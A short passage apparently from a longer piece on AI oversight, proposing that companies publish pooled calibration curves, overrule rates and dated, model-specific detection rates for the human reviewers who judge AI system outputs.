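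A calibration curve would show how often an overseer who says "90% sure" is right. One overseer will rarely give enough verdicts for a reliable curve, so most companies would have to publish one for all their overseers combined. They could also publish how often overseers answer "unsure", how often they overrule the AI system, and how often they are right to overrule it.

Every figure for reviewers' accuracy needs the date of the test and the name of the model whose output they judged. A useful entry might record that in October 2026 a company's reviewers caught 120 of 200 planted failures in transcripts from a named model and wrongly flagged 40 of 400 harmless transcripts. If the company has switched to a newer model, the entry should note that nobody has tested the reviewers on it.
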